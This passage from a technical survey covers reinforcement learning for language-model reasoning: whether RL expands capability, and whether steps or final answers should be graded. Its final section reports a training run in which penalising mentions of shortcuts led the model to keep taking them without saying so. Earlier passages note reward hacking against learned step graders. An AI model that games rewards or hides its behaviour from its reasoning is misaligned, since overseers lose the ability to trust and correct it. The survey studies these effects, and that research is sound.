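Several 2026 replies argue that the result depends on how the model is trained. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), reinforcement learning makes some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but too much training on problems the model already solves hides this gain by making others unsolvable. When the model was updated only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*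 (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. The result also depends on the type of task. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) finds no expansion on pure reasoning for a 7-billion-parameter model. On questions that required one search to build on another, reinforcement learning expanded the set of questions the model could solve, while fine-tuning on the same data shrank it.

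Yang's *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) also supports Yue and colleagues. It compared 20 released models with the models they were trained from and split each gain into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part, minus the problems that only the starting model solved, was at most 2.1 points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up under further attempts or a reading of the solutions.

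With tight limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, most of the change came from models finishing within the limit. Yang picked out problems on which the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens. The trained models scored 68% on these problems at that limit, while the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models scored 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning therefore comes from shorter writing. The starting models all wrote long chains already, so we can't infer much from this about a model like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write them during reinforcement learning.

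Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied where in a model's responses the gain from reinforcement learning arises. Training had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the responses, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is nine tenths of the gain from training. Making the base model begin with "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

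The 4% figure may understate the trained model's influence, because each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes afterwards, and the responses became almost twice as long. Using the base model's own most likely token at the same places, after the same opening, gave only 14.7%, so the trained model's choices contained something the base model lacked. Sharpening the base model's probabilities without training also brought no consistent gain on these problems.

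Part of this dispute is about words, as the task with two chains of numbers shows. Suppose a model follows an arrow forwards with probability 60%. It walks straight through ten steps about 0.6% of the time, and through 100 steps with probability 7 × 10⁻²³. If training on short walks raises the probability for each step to 99.9%, the model walks straight through 100 steps 90% of the time. This could be called sharpening, because each of those steps was already the model's most likely choice. But for anyone who needs all 100 steps it is a new ability, because no realistic number of attempts would have produced the whole walk before training.

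Yue and colleagues found that the training recipes of early 2025 rarely achieved this on standard tests. They studied open models with up to 32 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for much larger training runs. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 review, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The results on easy questions are consistent with that view.

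### Graded steps against answer rewards

Grading each step should help most when no attempt reaches the right answer. If a model fails all 16 attempts at a list of 100 swaps, rewarding only the final answer gives every attempt the same reward, so training can't favor the better ones. If a program checks every line, an attempt that is correct up to line 60 can get a higher reward than one that goes wrong on line 5.

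In 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps, using school word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on final answers needed fewer labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced the errors in those steps. A year later, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained a grader on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps, and it picked correct solutions to competition problems better than a grader trained on final answers. They used the grader to choose among finished solutions, which is safer than using it to provide rewards because the model that writes the solutions isn't trained to get high scores from the grader.

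DeepSeek tried step graders early in its work on R1 but gave them up. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct. Training with a learned grader also risks reward hacking, in which the model produces text that scores well without being right.

In theory, the advantage of grading steps may be smaller than it looks. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that learning from final outcomes needs more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. This is consistent with the theorems on demonstrated steps, because a demonstration can supply a step that the learner might never have tried, while a grade only judges a step already in the data. The theorem assumes that the data cover the situations a good solution passes through. That is a strong assumption for long chains,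 because a language model's situation is the entire text so far. The theorem limits only the difference in data, so grading steps could still reduce computation substantially.

Palandye and colleagues' own experiment favours graded steps. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and a weighted sum of two rewards, one for the share of correct steps and one for the final answer:

| Weight on steps | Weight on the answer | Accuracy |
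|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

However, a step counted as correct only if it matched a calculation in the reference solution, so the training used full worked solutions. These cost much more than answers, and the model might have learned as much by imitating them. The last calculation in a worked solution is usually the answer, so even the training in the first row probably rewarded right answers to some extent.

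Training on steps alone produced less valid reasoning than training on answers, although the paper's abstract says that grading steps made reasoning more valid. On 45 questions, 22% of the chains were valid after training on steps, compared with 40% after training on answers. The model trained on steps wrote many more of them than necessary and often contradicted itself. With a weight of 0.9 on steps and 0.1 on the answer, 60% of the chains were valid. A small answer reward may therefore keep the steps directed at the answer, although the sample is small.

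*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) also varied the two weights, using artificial logic tasks. Training on answers alone made the model worse at abductive tasks, which ask for an explanation for a set of observations. Giving the steps a weight of 0.2 was enough to prevent this.

In both experiments, a program could compare the steps with a known solution. When there is no known solution, the grader is usually another model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that answer rewards are reliable but don't show which steps were useful, while learned step graders give more detail but can be biased and gamed. For instance, a grader may give high step scores to a fluent but wrong solution. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by using the step scores of wrong solutions only to rank them against one another, so that a right answer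 still matters most.

Steps can also be graded without people. A common method is to let a model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. But a model can recover from a wrong step, so a high count doesn't prove the step was right.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to mark the steps of a solution by rewarding only its overall verdict. The grader reads the solution, reasons in writing, marks each step and then judges the whole. It earns the reward if that final judgment is right. For example, one solution gives 0 raised to a huge power as 1, on the grounds that any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A grader that detects this error is more likely to reject the solution and earn the reward, so training for correct verdicts also improves the step marks.

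Using 3,200 labelled solutions, this method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score at finding the first wrong step from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. An older 7-billion-parameter grader trained on human step labels scored 56.5, but much of the gap between the two trained graders may come from Qwen3 being a newer base model. The method should work less well when a grader can guess the verdict without checking the steps, or when a solution can succeed despite wrong steps.

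### When a reward changes what the model admits

Rewarding only the final answer doesn't constrain how the chain is worded. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) argues that such rewards don't ensure that the answer depends on the steps or that a reader could work out the answer from them. Models trained this way often do depend on their steps, as He and colleagues found for most of the models they tested by erasing the chains. Training can also reward steps for being honest or looking sensible, but this has a drawback.

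Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

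That run penalized the model for describing certain behavior in its reasoning, so the result isn't evidence against using a program to check the arithmetic in each line. It is more worrying for graders that read prose, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the behavior a grader penalizes while continuing to do it.
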